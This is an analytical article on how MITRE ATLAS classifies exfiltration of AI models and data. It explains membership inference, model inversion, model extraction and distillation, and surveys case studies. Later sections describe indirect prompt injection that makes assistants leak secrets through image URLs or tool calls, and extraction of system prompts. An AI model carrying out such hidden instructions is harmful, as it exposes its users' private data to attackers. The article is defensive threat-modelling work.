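# Where AML.T0024, Exfiltration via AI Inference API, sits in the MITRE ATLAS matrix

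## How the ATLAS matrix is built and how AML.T0024 entered it, 2020–2022

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it alongside an older and larger catalogue, ATT&CK, which covers ordinary intrusions into computer networks. Both give security teams a shared vocabulary, so if a report codes an attack as AML.T0024, a reader at another company can look up what the attacker did.

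AML.T0024 is called Exfiltration via AI Inference API. An inference API is the interface through which a user sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs. The entry covers attackers who use only that interface to obtain facts about the training data or a working copy of the model, which the owner meant to keep private. MITRE files this under the goal "Exfiltration". The placement needs some explaining because in ATT&CK the same heading covers an intruder copying documents off a company's servers.

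### Tactics and techniques

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique as the "how". In the password theft example from MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, obtaining credentials is the tactic, dumping them from the operating system is a technique, and dumping them from one particular store in Windows is a sub-technique. In the matrix, tactics are the columns and techniques are the cells beneath them.

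The action alone therefore doesn't determine the column. Deleting files to hide an intrusion belongs in a different column from deleting them to cripple the victim, and Strom and colleagues use almost exactly this example. They also treat tactics as tags, giving each technique one or more depending on what an attacker can achieve with it.

The original ATT&CK matrix had no Collection tactic, because gathering data and removing it looked like a single action. MITRE later separated them because they happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places. This narrowed Exfiltration to getting data out once the attacker has it. The techniques now listed there differ mostly by route, such as Bluetooth, a USB drive or someone else's cloud account.

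ATLAS takes over this scheme and most of the columns. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so any count needs a release number attached. In release 2026.07, the data file MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and 14 of them cite a counterpart in ATT&CK. (ATT&CK's own list has since shifted a little. In April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), Defense Evasion became two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS still has the old name.)

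AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers gaining any level of access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to influence over the physical scene its sensors record. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack by training a stand-in model, poisoning the target, or crafting inputs that will fool it. Strom and colleagues had expected other domains to need columns of their own. AI did because a company that sells access to its model lets any customer reach an attacker's target without breaking in.

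ATLAS also numbers its columns. AI Model Access is 4th, AI Attack Staging 13th, Exfiltration 15th, and Impact, which covers the harm done, 16th and last. These four columns follow a plausible sequence for an attack, in which the attacker reaches the model, prepares, takes something and does damage. The order is only a rough guide, because real attacks on AI systems move back and forth between the columns. MITRE also describes ATT&CK's tactics as unordered.

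MITRE adapted the definition of Exfiltration from ATT&CK, changing the opening and keeping much of the rest. The attacker is now trying to steal "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system" rather than just data. Elsewhere in the file, MITRE counts models, datasets and the data produced by interacting with a model as AI artifacts, which on its face is broad enough to cover AML.T0024. But the definition still describes stealing data "from your network", typically over a command and control channel, which intruders use to direct machines they already control. Someone who only queries an API needs no such channel, and objections to placing AML.T0024 under Exfiltration can build on this mismatch.

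### The 2020 threat matrix

The technique's placement under Exfiltration predates ATLAS. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix ("ML" for machine learning) with 11 other organisations, by MITRE's count. A version from 16 October, six days before the launch, survives as *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020). Its seven columns include Exfiltration.

That column already held everything now in AML.T0024. Its heading "Exfiltration Over ML Inference API" covered model inversion, membership inference and model stealing, each with a sentence or so of description. The column also included "Insecure Storage", for attackers who take models or data from badly protected storage. So in 2021 MITRE already had a place for attacks through the API and did not have to choose one.

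The 2020 matrix gave no reason for placing this entry under Exfiltration, but it came with a general rule for reading the columns. "Persistence", which in ATT&CK is short for persistence in a corporate network, was to mean persistence in the ML subsystem. If Exfiltration is read the same way, the relevant boundary is around the model rather than the company network. An API answer that reveals a training record has then crossed that boundary, even if the company meant to send the answer. This reading is an inference from the general rule, but it would explain the choice.

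In its 2020 launch announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, Microsoft reported that model stealing was not the attacker's end goal and led to evasion, meaning inputs that trick the model into a wrong answer. If that is right, theft is a stage on the way to harm, which is another reason to place it in a column just before Impact. The matrix also had a separate Impact entry for stolen intellectual property, covering both copied models and private data taken over inference APIs. It therefore already separated the act of taking from the damage to the owner, as ATLAS still does.

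Microsoft said that it and MITRE had vetted the behaviours in the matrix as effective against production systems. Six years later, MITRE itself grades membership inference and inversion as having succeeded only in research settings, which weakens that claim.

The dates in the ATLAS file fit this history. The collection is dated 23 October 2020, the day after Microsoft's announcement, so MITRE evidently counts the threat matrix as the start of ATLAS. AML.T0024 and its three sub-techniques date from 13 May 2021, as do AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. The record for the Exfiltration tactic came later than AML.T0024, on 24 January 2022, when MITRE created ten of the 14 tactic records that cite ATT&CK. The other four followed between 2023 and 2025.

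Perhaps MITRE pointed to ATT&CK's tactics until 2022 and then wrote AI versions of them. The file dates its entries but not the links between techniques and columns, so it doesn't prove which column held AML.T0024 in the meantime. Since the 2020 matrix and the 2026 file both put it in the same column, the simplest reading is that it never moved.

### What AML.T0024 covers

The current definition begins "Adversaries may exfiltrate private information via AI Model Inference API Access", and the last five words link to AML.T0040, a separate entry for having that access. The definition also covers leaks of information about training data, which may include personal information, and extraction of the model itself. MITRE lists the technique as applying to predictive, generative and agentic AI. MITRE last modified the record in May 2026, so the wording may differ from that of 2021.

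The AML.T0024 record doesn't reference an ATT&CK technique, though many ATLAS entries do. Establish Accounts, for example, cites the corresponding ATT&CK entry. For AML.T0024, MITRE took the Exfiltration column from ATT&CK but had to write the technique itself. A later release could add a reference, because ATT&CK gained some AI-focused techniques in October 2026, as the autumn edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced.

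The three sub-techniques are grouped together because they use the same channel, the inference API. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for engineers, lists membership inference, model inversion and model stealing as separate threats, and they differ a good deal in what the attacker learns.

In membership inference, AML.T0024.000, an attacker who already has a record tries to learn whether it was in the model's training set. The attacker sends the record to the model and receives a prediction with confidence scores. Models often give higher confidence to examples from their training data than to similar examples from outside it, so an unusually confident prediction is evidence that the record was in the training set.

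One way to learn what level of confidence is unusual, described in University of Idaho's *Lecture 12 Privacy Attacks against ML* (2023), is to train several "shadow models" that imitate the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, and can train a small classifier to distinguish the scores for those records from the scores for other records. The attacker then runs that classifier on the target's scores for *x*. ATLAS also mentions strategies that use score statistics without a shadow model.

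Just confirming that a person's record is in a training set can be damaging. MIT's course page *Data Privacy and Security* gives the example of a model trained only on patients with HIV, where anyone who learns that a person's record is in the set also learns the diagnosis. MITRE's definition is wider than the name suggests because it also covers global characteristics of the training data, which might include the share of patients over 60.

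In model inversion, AML.T0024.001, the attacker doesn't have the training record and tries to reconstruct it. Against a face-recognition model, for example, the attacker sends an arbitrary image and reads the confidence score for one named person. The attacker then repeatedly alters the image slightly and resends it, keeping any change that raises the score. After many rounds, the image may come to resemble that person's face.

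A simpler version works on tabular data. An attacker who knows all of a person's record except one sensitive field can submit the record once for each value the field might take, then pick the value whose output best fits the known facts. Both versions produce an estimate, and a reconstructed face may be closer to an average of the training photos than to any one of them. MITRE's definition ties the attack to the confidence scores that an API returns. An API that returns only a label gives the attacker much less information.

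In model extraction, AML.T0024.002, the attacker tries to copy the model itself. The attacker sends a large number of inputs, stores every output, and uses the outputs as labels to train a separate model offline. This copy behaves like the target but does not contain its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The attacker does not need to infer anything about the original training data. One motive MITRE gives is to avoid paying the fee for each query.

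With language models, this is usually called distillation. In the ATLAS case study AML.CS0056, MITRE records that the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sent more than 16 million queries to Anthropic's model Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and trained their own models on the responses. MITRE classifies the querying and training as AML.T0024.002, under Exfiltration. It classifies what the companies gained, Claude's capabilities at a fraction of the development cost, as intellectual property theft, under Impact. The 2020 matrix made the same split between taking and damage.

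### How strong the evidence is

ATT&CK is based mainly on real attacks. Strom and colleagues warned that a catalogue built the same way in a field with few reported attacks might have to include a lot of theory and many findings from red teams, who attack systems with permission to test them. ATLAS is in that position, and since September 2025 it has graded its techniques by the settings in which they have worked or been used. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. Feasible means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and Realized means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

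| Entry in the 2020 matrix | Entry in ATLAS 2026.07 | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration Over ML Inference API | AML.T0024, Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Realized |
| Training Data Membership Inference | AML.T0024.000, Infer Training Data Membership | Feasible |
| ML Model Inversion | AML.T0024.001, Invert AI Model | Feasible |
| ML Model Stealing | AML.T0024.002, Extract AI Model | Realized |
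| Insecure Storage (nearest match) | AML.T0025, Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Realized |

MITRE grades AML.T0024 as Realized, but among its sub-techniques only extraction has that grade. Someone who filters the matrix for real-world attacks and reads only the parent entry could easily conclude that criminals are running membership inference against deployed models. MITRE's grades don't support that conclusion, but they don't rule it out either, because the queries in such an attack can look like ordinary API use and victims may not notice an attack to report it.

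### Theft by ordinary intrusion

AML.T0025, Exfiltration via Cyber Means, is next to AML.T0024 in the same column. It covers the use of traditional methods to steal AI artifacts or other information the attacker wants. MITRE describes it in one sentence and refers readers to ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic for details. Like AML.T0024, it doesn't reference an individual ATT&CK technique, but in this case that is because the whole ATT&CK column applies. Its listed platform is "Enterprise", ATT&CK's term for ordinary corporate systems, whereas the platforms listed for AML.T0024 are kinds of AI.

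In case study AML.CS0058, researchers from Skyld took apart the Android version of Google Photos and recovered its model files. Some of the files were encrypted, so the researchers intercepted the decrypted versions as the app loaded them to run. This differs from extraction, in which an attacker trains an imitation from a model's answers. MITRE codes the recovery as AML.T0025.

The next step in the same record is full access to the models, under AI Model Access, so this attack reached column 15 before column 4. Someone extracting a model through its API goes in the reverse order, because they need access to the model before they can steal it.

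AML.T0024 and AML.T0025 differ in how the information gets out, and either can involve an AI system. In AML.CS0059, researchers got Microsoft's assistant Copilot to put a secret into the web address of an image, then routed the request for that image through Microsoft Teams to their own server. MITRE coded that last step as AML.T0025.

### One column by choice

The ATLAS file links AML.T0024 to one tactic, Exfiltration, though the format allows a technique to link to several. AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), in which an attacker gets an AI agent to use its tools, links to Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), which covers getting a language model past its safeguards, links to two tactics. The *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* already listed evasion attacks under both Defense Evasion and Impact.

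In release 2026.07, AML.T0024 and its three sub-techniques are all listed only under the Exfiltration tactic. MITRE could also have given the sub-techniques different tactics. In ATT&CK, a sub-technique need not have all of its parent's tactics, so a parent can appear in two columns while one of its sub-techniques appears in only one. Under the same rule, model extraction could have had a second tactic, for attackers who want the copy to prepare a further attack, while membership inference stayed only under Exfiltration.

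## API access, proxy models and model extraction as separate entries

ATLAS lists model extraction only under Exfiltration, but people also copy models for reasons other than theft. MITRE has separate techniques for those purposes under other tactics, so one series of queries can fall under three tactics. AML.T0040, under AI Model Access, covers the attacker's access to the model through queries. AML.T0005, under AI Attack Staging, covers obtaining a stand-in for the target to prepare later attacks. AML.T0024, under Exfiltration, covers taking something of value.

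The division is hard to apply when the attacker copies a model, because the queries and the training are the same whether the aim is to steal the model or to attack it.

### Ways of reaching the model

AML.T0040, AI Model Inference API Access, is a precondition for AML.T0024. The definition of AML.T0024 links to AML.T0040, but AML.T0040 doesn't link back. Under AML.T0040, MITRE lists three uses for API access: learning about the model, such as which kinds of object it recognises (Discovery); preparing an attack by crafting deceptive inputs and checking that they work (AI Attack Staging); and sending it data that causes harm, for example to get malware past a detector (Impact). MITRE doesn't list Exfiltration there.

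This is probably an oversight, since AML.T0024 depends on the API access described in AML.T0040. But a reader who starts at AML.T0040 won't find AML.T0024 among its links. MITRE also describes AML.T0040 as "legitimate access", which suits a paying customer better than someone using a false account.

Attackers can also reach a model through a product that contains it, which ATLAS lists as AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047). The product's logs or metadata may reveal the model's outputs. Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) means the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. An attacker with full access has little need for a proxy model, since a proxy is a substitute for that access.

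### Why attackers build proxies

An attacker trying to get spam past an email filter can use the filter's parameters, if they have them, to calculate which changes to a message would improve its score most. An attacker with only API access has to try changes and watch the results, which takes more queries to a service that the owner may be monitoring.

An attacker can get around this by training a similar filter as a proxy, finding a message that fools it, and sending that message to the real filter. MITRE calls this technique Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002). It works if the two filters are similar enough that a message that fools the proxy also fools the real one.

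MITRE lists three ways to get a proxy model. The attacker can train one on data or other material resembling the target's (AML.T0005.000), train one on the target's answers (AML.T0005.001), or use an off-the-shelf model (AML.T0005.002). Only the second requires querying the target. An attacker who downloads a public model has taken nothing from the victim, which is a good reason to keep AML.T0005 as a whole out of Exfiltration.

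In case study AML.CS0012, for example, MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face identification service. The team queried the service's API to list the people it could recognise, then built a proxy model from open-source data and used it to design a printed patch that made the service misidentify faces. MITRE codes the queries as Discovery and the proxy model as AI Attack Staging, and it records no theft because none took place.

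An attacker can also use a proxy model in an attack that belongs under Exfiltration. MITRE notes that membership inference may use a shadow model (an imitation of the target) obtained through AML.T0005.001. The separate staging entry is useful here because the attacker's goal is to learn whether someone's record was in the training data, and the shadow model is only a tool for doing so.

### One method, two entries

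Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) and Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) are much harder to tell apart. MITRE's definitions of the two appear side by side in D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences. Both use the same two sentences to describe the method, which is to query the API and train a copy on the answers.

Replication and extraction differ only in purpose. For replication, MITRE describes the copy as a resource for staging an attack, such as evading the original model or spamming it with junk data. For extraction, MITRE mentions avoiding per-query fees and links to AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004), an entry under Impact.

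This follows ATT&CK's rule that a tactic is the "why" of an action. But MITRE's definition of Exfiltration covers stealing data both for its value as intellectual property and "for use in staging future operations". By that wording, copying a model to attack the original is still exfiltration.

In case study AML.CS0010, Microsoft's AI red team entered the network of an internal Azure service, took the model file and training data, and used them offline to craft inputs that would fool the live model. MITRE puts the theft under Exfiltration, as AML.T0025, and the crafting under AI Attack Staging. If the team had copied the model through its API for the same purpose, AML.T0005.001 would have covered the copying, and the attack would probably have had no Exfiltration step. So the attacker's purpose can't fully explain which tactic MITRE assigns, and it also seems to matter whether the attacker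 takes the original file or trains an imitation.

MITRE also gives the two entries different maturity grades, Demonstrated for replication and Realized for extraction. A security team that filters the matrix for real attacks will therefore find the method only under extraction. The grades are reasonable if they describe what people have used the copies for, but they don't measure how well the copying works, which is the same in both cases.

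Other catalogues manage without the split. RAND's *Model Extraction*, from the American research organisation, has one entry for training a clone on a model's answers. Its list of uses includes imitation products and attacks on the original, for which RAND compares the clone to a training range. This is simpler for anyone who mainly wants to stop the copying. ATLAS's version is more informative when an analyst is reconstructing an attack and already knows what the attacker wanted. (MITRE divides the recovery of system prompts, the hidden instructions that configure a chatbot, in a similar way.)

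### The translation attack, coded both ways

Case study AML.CS0005 shows how similar the two codings are. In 2020, Eric Wallace and colleagues at UC Berkeley attacked Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran Translate. They used published papers to identify the kinds of data and model architecture behind the services, and gathered similar data and architectures. Then they queried the public services, paired each sentence with its translation, and trained their own model on the pairs. MITRE describes the copy as close in quality to the production systems.

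The researchers then searched the copy for inputs that produced bad translations and tried them on the original live services. On the Google and Systran websites, the inputs caused vulgar output, missing sentences and changes to targeted words.

| What the researchers did | ATLAS coding | Coding as theft |
|---|---|---|
| Queried the services and kept the translations | AML.T0040 (AI Model Access) | AML.T0040 (AI Model Access) |
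| Trained a copy on the sentence pairs | AML.T0005.001 (AI Attack Staging) | AML.T0024.002 (Exfiltration) |
| Ended up with a working copy of a private model | AML.T0048.004 (Impact) | AML.T0048.004 (Impact) |
| Used the copy to find misleading inputs | AML.T0043.002 (AI Attack Staging) | None |
| Made the live services mistranslate | AML.T0015 and AML.T0031 (Impact) | None |

A thief could have stopped after the third row and started using the copy for free. Up to that point, only the code for training the copy changes.

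MITRE's coding is odd because it includes intellectual property theft as a harm but has no Exfiltration step to account for the theft. The definition of AML.T0048.004 doesn't cover this route either, since it mentions models stolen through Exfiltration "or" through Extract AI Model, but not replication. The "or" is also odd, because Extract AI Model is an Exfiltration technique.

The staging code is still defensible, because the researchers used the copy to prepare an attack. But they also showed that an outsider could steal the model, and MITRE could have recorded both by adding AML.T0024.002 as a further step.

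The distinction would have come too late to help the companies under attack. A translation service receives requests for translations, and these look the same whichever entry applies until the attacker uses the copied model.

### What the case studies count

The choice of code affects estimates of how common these attacks are. Release 2026.07 has 68 case studies. Among the first 20, which MITRE created between October 2020 and October 2023, two use AML.T0005.001 and four use AML.T0005 in some other form. Three use AML.T0025, exfiltration by ordinary cyber means. None uses AML.T0024 or its sub-techniques, so a count based only on the Exfiltration column would miss the cases in which someone copied a model by querying it.

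The other early case with AML.T0005.001, besides the translation attack, is AML.CS0008. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its model's scores in message headers. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a copy of the model. They used the copy to find which words the filter scored favorably ("calculation", "asset") and which it scored unfavorably ("software", "unsub"), then used this to write malicious emails that got through.

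MITRE codes the access as AML.T0047 because the researchers went through a product. MITRE describes the result as a functional copy of Proofpoint's model, but the record has no intellectual property theft step, unlike the record for the translation case. There may be a reason for the difference, but the definitions don't include one.

MITRE's coding also varies within AML.T0005. In AML.CS0014, Kaspersky researchers ran malware and clean files through their company's own detector and trained a proxy model on its verdicts. MITRE codes this as acquiring a dataset and then as the parent technique, AML.T0005, although it sounds like replication. A search for the replication sub-technique, AML.T0005.001, would therefore miss it.

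A staging code does not always mean that an attack followed, either. In AML.CS0007, researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from public information while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. MITRE codes their model as a proxy under AML.T0005.000, the last step in the record. The worry was that someone could misuse a rebuilt GPT-2, which has little to do with attacking the original.

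### Defences against copying

MITRE maps output obfuscation (AML.M0002) and query limits (AML.M0004) to both replication and extraction. This gives some support to treating replication and extraction as one problem, because neither defence depends on what the copy is for. Obfuscation returns less detail, for example by showing fewer results or rounding the numbers. Query limits cap how many requests a user can send, which leaves a copier with fewer labelled examples.

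For AML.T0005's other two forms, proxies built from gathered material or off-the-shelf models, MITRE recommends publishing less technical information about the real model (AML.M0000). It doesn't map this measure to replication. For a defender, replication therefore has more in common with extraction, two columns away, than with the other ways of getting a proxy. The matrix sorts attacks by goal rather than by remedy, so this similarity isn't a decisive objection to the split. It does mean a company can respond to suspicious queries without first working out which entry applies.

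Both defences have weaknesses. A spam filter can hide its scores and still do its job, but a translation service or chatbot has to return the text that the copier trains on. Query limits are less effective when attackers spread their requests across many accounts, which MITRE warns they may do. According to Anthropic, attackers were doing this on a very large scale by 2026.

### Distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All the fraudulent accounts together averaged roughly 700 exchanges each. Use probably varied between accounts, but an average that low suggests why limits on individual accounts may not be enough.

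Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it reported that the companies got access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

MITRE added these services to ATLAS on 30 March 2026 as AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005), a way of acquiring infrastructure. These proxies pass on requests and are unrelated to proxy models. In the new entry, MITRE names distillation as a way to carry out AML.T0024 and cites Anthropic's post, but does not mention AML.T0005. This fits the rule about purpose, since the three companies apparently wanted Claude's abilities for their own products, not to fool Claude.

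The definition of extraction fits less well. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and training on that text is ordinary copying. But Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores its own attempts receive. A model trained this way benefits from Claude's judgement without having to imitate Claude's answers, so it isn't obviously the "functional copy" that AML.T0024.002 describes.

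The evidence for the campaigns comes from Anthropic, which says it was the victim. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. It competes with the three companies and used the post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. MITRE's case study, AML.CS0056, cites no other source.

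Even if the account is accurate, people can disagree about whether this was theft. Fortune (2026) covered the accusation as a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", which AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic calls the campaigns illicit, but its post never uses the words "theft" or "intellectual property". MITRE went further than Anthropic by coding the case as AML.T0048.004.

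Training a model on another model's answers is the same process whether or not the owner agrees to it, so it counts as extraction under AML.T0024.002 only when the owner hasn't given permission. If AI companies accepted customers training on answers they had paid for, much of what ATLAS now classifies as extraction would become ordinary use. Replication under AML.T0005.001 would be less affected, because a copy made to attack the original is still preparation for an attack, even if the attacker paid for every query.

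## Language-model leakage and the change from "ML" to "AI", 2023–2026

The Exfiltration column has six techniques in release 2026.07. AML.T0024 and AML.T0025, which covers theft by ordinary intrusion, date from May 2021. The other four, which MITRE added between October 2023 and September 2025, all concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

A classifier such as a spam filter returns a label and perhaps a score, while a chatbot returns text and may have hidden instructions, access to internal documents and tools for sending email. An attacker therefore has more to steal from a chatbot and more ways to get it out. Some of the new entries cover attacks that AML.T0024 could also cover, so an analyst now has to choose which entry to use.

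### Leaks through a chatbot's answers

MITRE created the first two of these entries on 25 October 2023, in the same batch as LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), which covers inputs that get a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its original ones. Twelve days later, MITRE (2023) announced that it and Microsoft had added a focus on generative AI to ATLAS to address the weaknesses of systems like ChatGPT and Bard.

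Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) covers theft of the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The model receives these instructions as text along with the user's message, rather than storing them in its weights, so an attacker may be able to get it to repeat them in a reply. MITRE (2026) also counts reading the prompt from a configuration file, which doesn't involve the model.

LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) is broader. It covers prompts that induce a model to reveal sensitive information, which may come from proprietary training data, connected data sources, or other users. Training data can leak from the weights because a model may memorise a passage and reproduce it when given the opening words. Connected data stays in the company's systems until the model looks it up. Another user's information might leak if the service fails to keep sessions separate. In all of these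 cases, the information leaves in the model's answer, as it does under AML.T0024.

### Leaks through rendering and tools

The next two entries deal with attackers who never see the model's answer. Such an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page for someone's assistant to read, which MITRE calls indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001). If it works, the assistant may find the secret, but it will be in the victim's chat window, and the attacker still needs a way to get it out.

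LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), from April 2025, covers one way to send the secret to the attacker. The hidden instructions tell the assistant to include an image in its reply, with the secret in the image's web address. When the victim's app displays the reply, it requests the image from the attacker's server without the victim clicking anything, and that request contains the secret.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison described a leak of this kind on 26 May 2026. He quotes a report that messages from an AI agent could contain external images, so opening a compromised message could send data to an attacker (Willison, 2026). The agent had access to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, which can create download links that work without a further login. An attacker needed only such a link to download the whole file.

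MITRE added Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) in September 2025, as part of a group of agent-related entries that MITRE says it developed with the security company Zenity. In this technique, the agent itself sends the data, using a tool with write access. It might email the data, save it in a document the attacker can read, or update a customer record. The attacker may control a legitimate tool through prompt injection or supply a malicious one.

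MITRE grades AML.T0086 as Realized, its highest level of evidence. AML.T0057 is Demonstrated and AML.T0056 only Feasible.

Restricting where an agent can send data helps, but an attacker may still be able to exploit a permitted destination. Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, allowed web traffic only to certain domains by default. Willison reports that the security firm Prompt Armor noticed Anthropic's own API domain among them and built an attack that used it. AML.T0086 fits this attack better than AML.T0024, even though the data goes to an AI company's API, because the attacker uses the API only as a permitted destination for files and learns nothing from a model's answers.

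The column now classifies theft in two ways. AML.T0024, AML.T0025, AML.T0077 and AML.T0086 describe how data leaves, as most of ATT&CK's exfiltration techniques do. AML.T0056 and AML.T0057 mainly describe what the attacker takes. A single leak can therefore be correctly classified under one entry of each kind.

### When a model recites its training text

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on old customer emails. An attacker types the opening line of the company's standard reply, and the model continues with a real customer's name and phone number. This is LLM Data Leakage because the attacker crafted a prompt that makes the model leak private training data.

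It also looks a lot like Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001). The attacker queried an API and recovered part of the training set, which is the result that entry describes. But MITRE ties inversion to confidence scores, and the attacker in this example read only the text.

The attack fits inversion better if the attacker uses confidence scores to recover the training data. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and some APIs return these probabilities, which can serve as confidence scores. The attacker could generate many continuations and keep those with unusually high probabilities, because memorised text tends to score high. The attacker would still get the text by having the model write it out rather than by adjusting a guess until the score rises.

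| Step | Coded as leakage | Coded as inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Gets access to the chatbot's API | AML.T0040 | AML.T0040 |
| Prompts it to continue a likely training passage | AML.T0057 | AML.T0024.001 |
| Uses probabilities to pick out memorised text | No separate entry needed | AML.T0024.001 |
| Maturity of the main technique | Demonstrated | Feasible |

Both codings put the leak under Exfiltration, so the choice between them doesn't affect a count by column. It does affect how strong the evidence looks, because MITRE grades leakage one level higher than inversion. But AML.T0057 has a single grade that also covers leaks from connected data and other users, so the higher grade doesn't prove that recitation has worked on realistic systems.

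AML.T0057 is the better choice when the attacker only prompts the model and reads the answer, while AML.T0024.001 suits attacks that depend on the scores. The parent, AML.T0024, covers private information taken through an inference API, so it fits either case. Someone looking for all cases of leaked training data should therefore search for both AML.T0024 and AML.T0057, then discard the AML.T0057 cases where the data came from elsewhere.

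### System prompts under two tactics

System prompts appear under Exfiltration as AML.T0056 and under Discovery as AML.T0069.002, a sub-technique of Discover LLM System Information. The two entries again differ in the attacker's purpose. Exfiltration covers taking the prompt for its own value, such as to copy a rival's product, while Discovery covers reading it to learn a chatbot's restrictions and get around them.

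AML.T0056 used to cover both. An early 2025 copy from MISP, an open-source platform for sharing information about cyberattacks, still has the older definition. It called the instructions a "meta prompt" and said attackers might want them to learn about the system's internal workings or to steal valuable intellectual property. The current definition mentions only intellectual property. MITRE may have dropped the other reason because AML.T0069 now covers it, which would make the two definitions easier to tell apart.

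A company usually sees only the conversation, and the request looks the same whatever the attacker plans to do next. MITRE's cross-references lean towards Discovery here. The jailbreaking entry mentions attackers who get past a model's safeguards to reveal information, and it links to AML.T0069 and AML.T0057 but not to AML.T0056.

### Data the assistant looks up

Many companies connect their assistants to internal documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a database for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. If an attacker gets the assistant to retrieve confidential passages, MITRE classifies this as Data from AI Services (AML.T0085), under Collection. Its two sub-techniques cover RAG databases and data that an agent fetches with its tools.

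The assistant may have wider permissions than the person using it. A junior employee who can't open the payroll folder might be able to get its contents by asking an assistant that can. MITRE mentions this risk, and it helps explain why the assistant has its own entry even though ATLAS already had one for taking data from shared repositories such as SharePoint (AML.T0036).

AML.T0057 overlaps with AML.T0085 because it includes leaks from data sources connected to the model. AML.T0085, the Collection entry, fits well when the attacker is an outsider, because the assistant gathers the payroll data in one step (AML.T0085) and emails it to the attacker in another (AML.T0086). A defender could stop the attack at either step, for example by limiting what the assistant can read or requiring approval before it sends email.

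The division between gathering and removing data is much less useful if the attacker is the person typing. The employee's question makes the assistant collect the data, and the answer delivers it in the same exchange. An analyst could reasonably code AML.T0085 for the lookup and AML.T0057 for the answer, or only one of the two.

### Choosing an entry

In *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS* (2026), Sarah Crone of the security company Expel describes two rules its analysts use to deal with this: give each detection one primary technique, and label the behaviour observed instead of the intent suspected. The second rule is sensible for live alerts, when nobody knows yet what the attacker wants. But ATLAS separates some entries only by intent, including the two for system prompts, and the rule doesn't help analysts choose between those. A company would have to pick a default and use it consistently.

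The table below follows the observed behaviour as far as possible.

| Where the secret is | How it gets out | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, in the weights | Attacker works it out from confidence scores | AML.T0024.001 |
| Training data, in the weights | Model writes it out when prompted | AML.T0057 |
| System prompt | Model repeats it, or attacker reads the file | AML.T0056 if taken for its value, AML.T0069.002 if to learn about the system |
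| Another user's data | Model includes it in an answer | AML.T0057 |
| Connected documents or tools | Assistant has retrieved it, but it hasn't left yet | AML.T0085 |
| Anything the assistant can read | Victim's app loads an image or similar content | AML.T0077 |
| Anything the agent can read | Agent sends or saves it with a tool | AML.T0086 |
| Files on a server or device | Ordinary intrusion | AML.T0025 |

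MITRE doesn't always follow these distinctions when it codes cases. For the Copilot case, AML.CS0059, it chose AML.T0025 even though the secret was sent out in an image's URL.

### The renaming

AML.T0024 used to be called Exfiltration via ML Inference API, the name it has in a copy of the ATLAS data held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. That copy also puts the technique under Exfiltration, which is further evidence that it stayed in the same column throughout. Another copy, which CIRCL synchronised on 25 November 2024, lists AML.T0005 under a name that also has "ML" in it, Create Proxy ML Model.

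MITRE seems to have changed "ML" to "AI" in stages. The early 2025 copy from MISP dates from 12 March 2025 or later, because it includes entries that MITRE created that day. In that copy, AML.T0040 is already called AI Model Inference API Access, but the sub-techniques of AML.T0024 still have names like Invert ML Model. MITRE then revised 11 of the 16 tactic records on 9 April 2025, according to the dates in MITRE's file. It also published an update that month, so April is the most likely date for the rest of the renaming. This can't be confirmed from the technique records, because later edits have replaced their modification dates.

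The definitions don't state why MITRE changed "ML" to "AI". One plausible reason is that by 2025 most of the new entries concerned chatbots and agents, which most people call "AI". Another is that agents include ordinary software, such as tools and configuration files, that "machine learning" describes badly.

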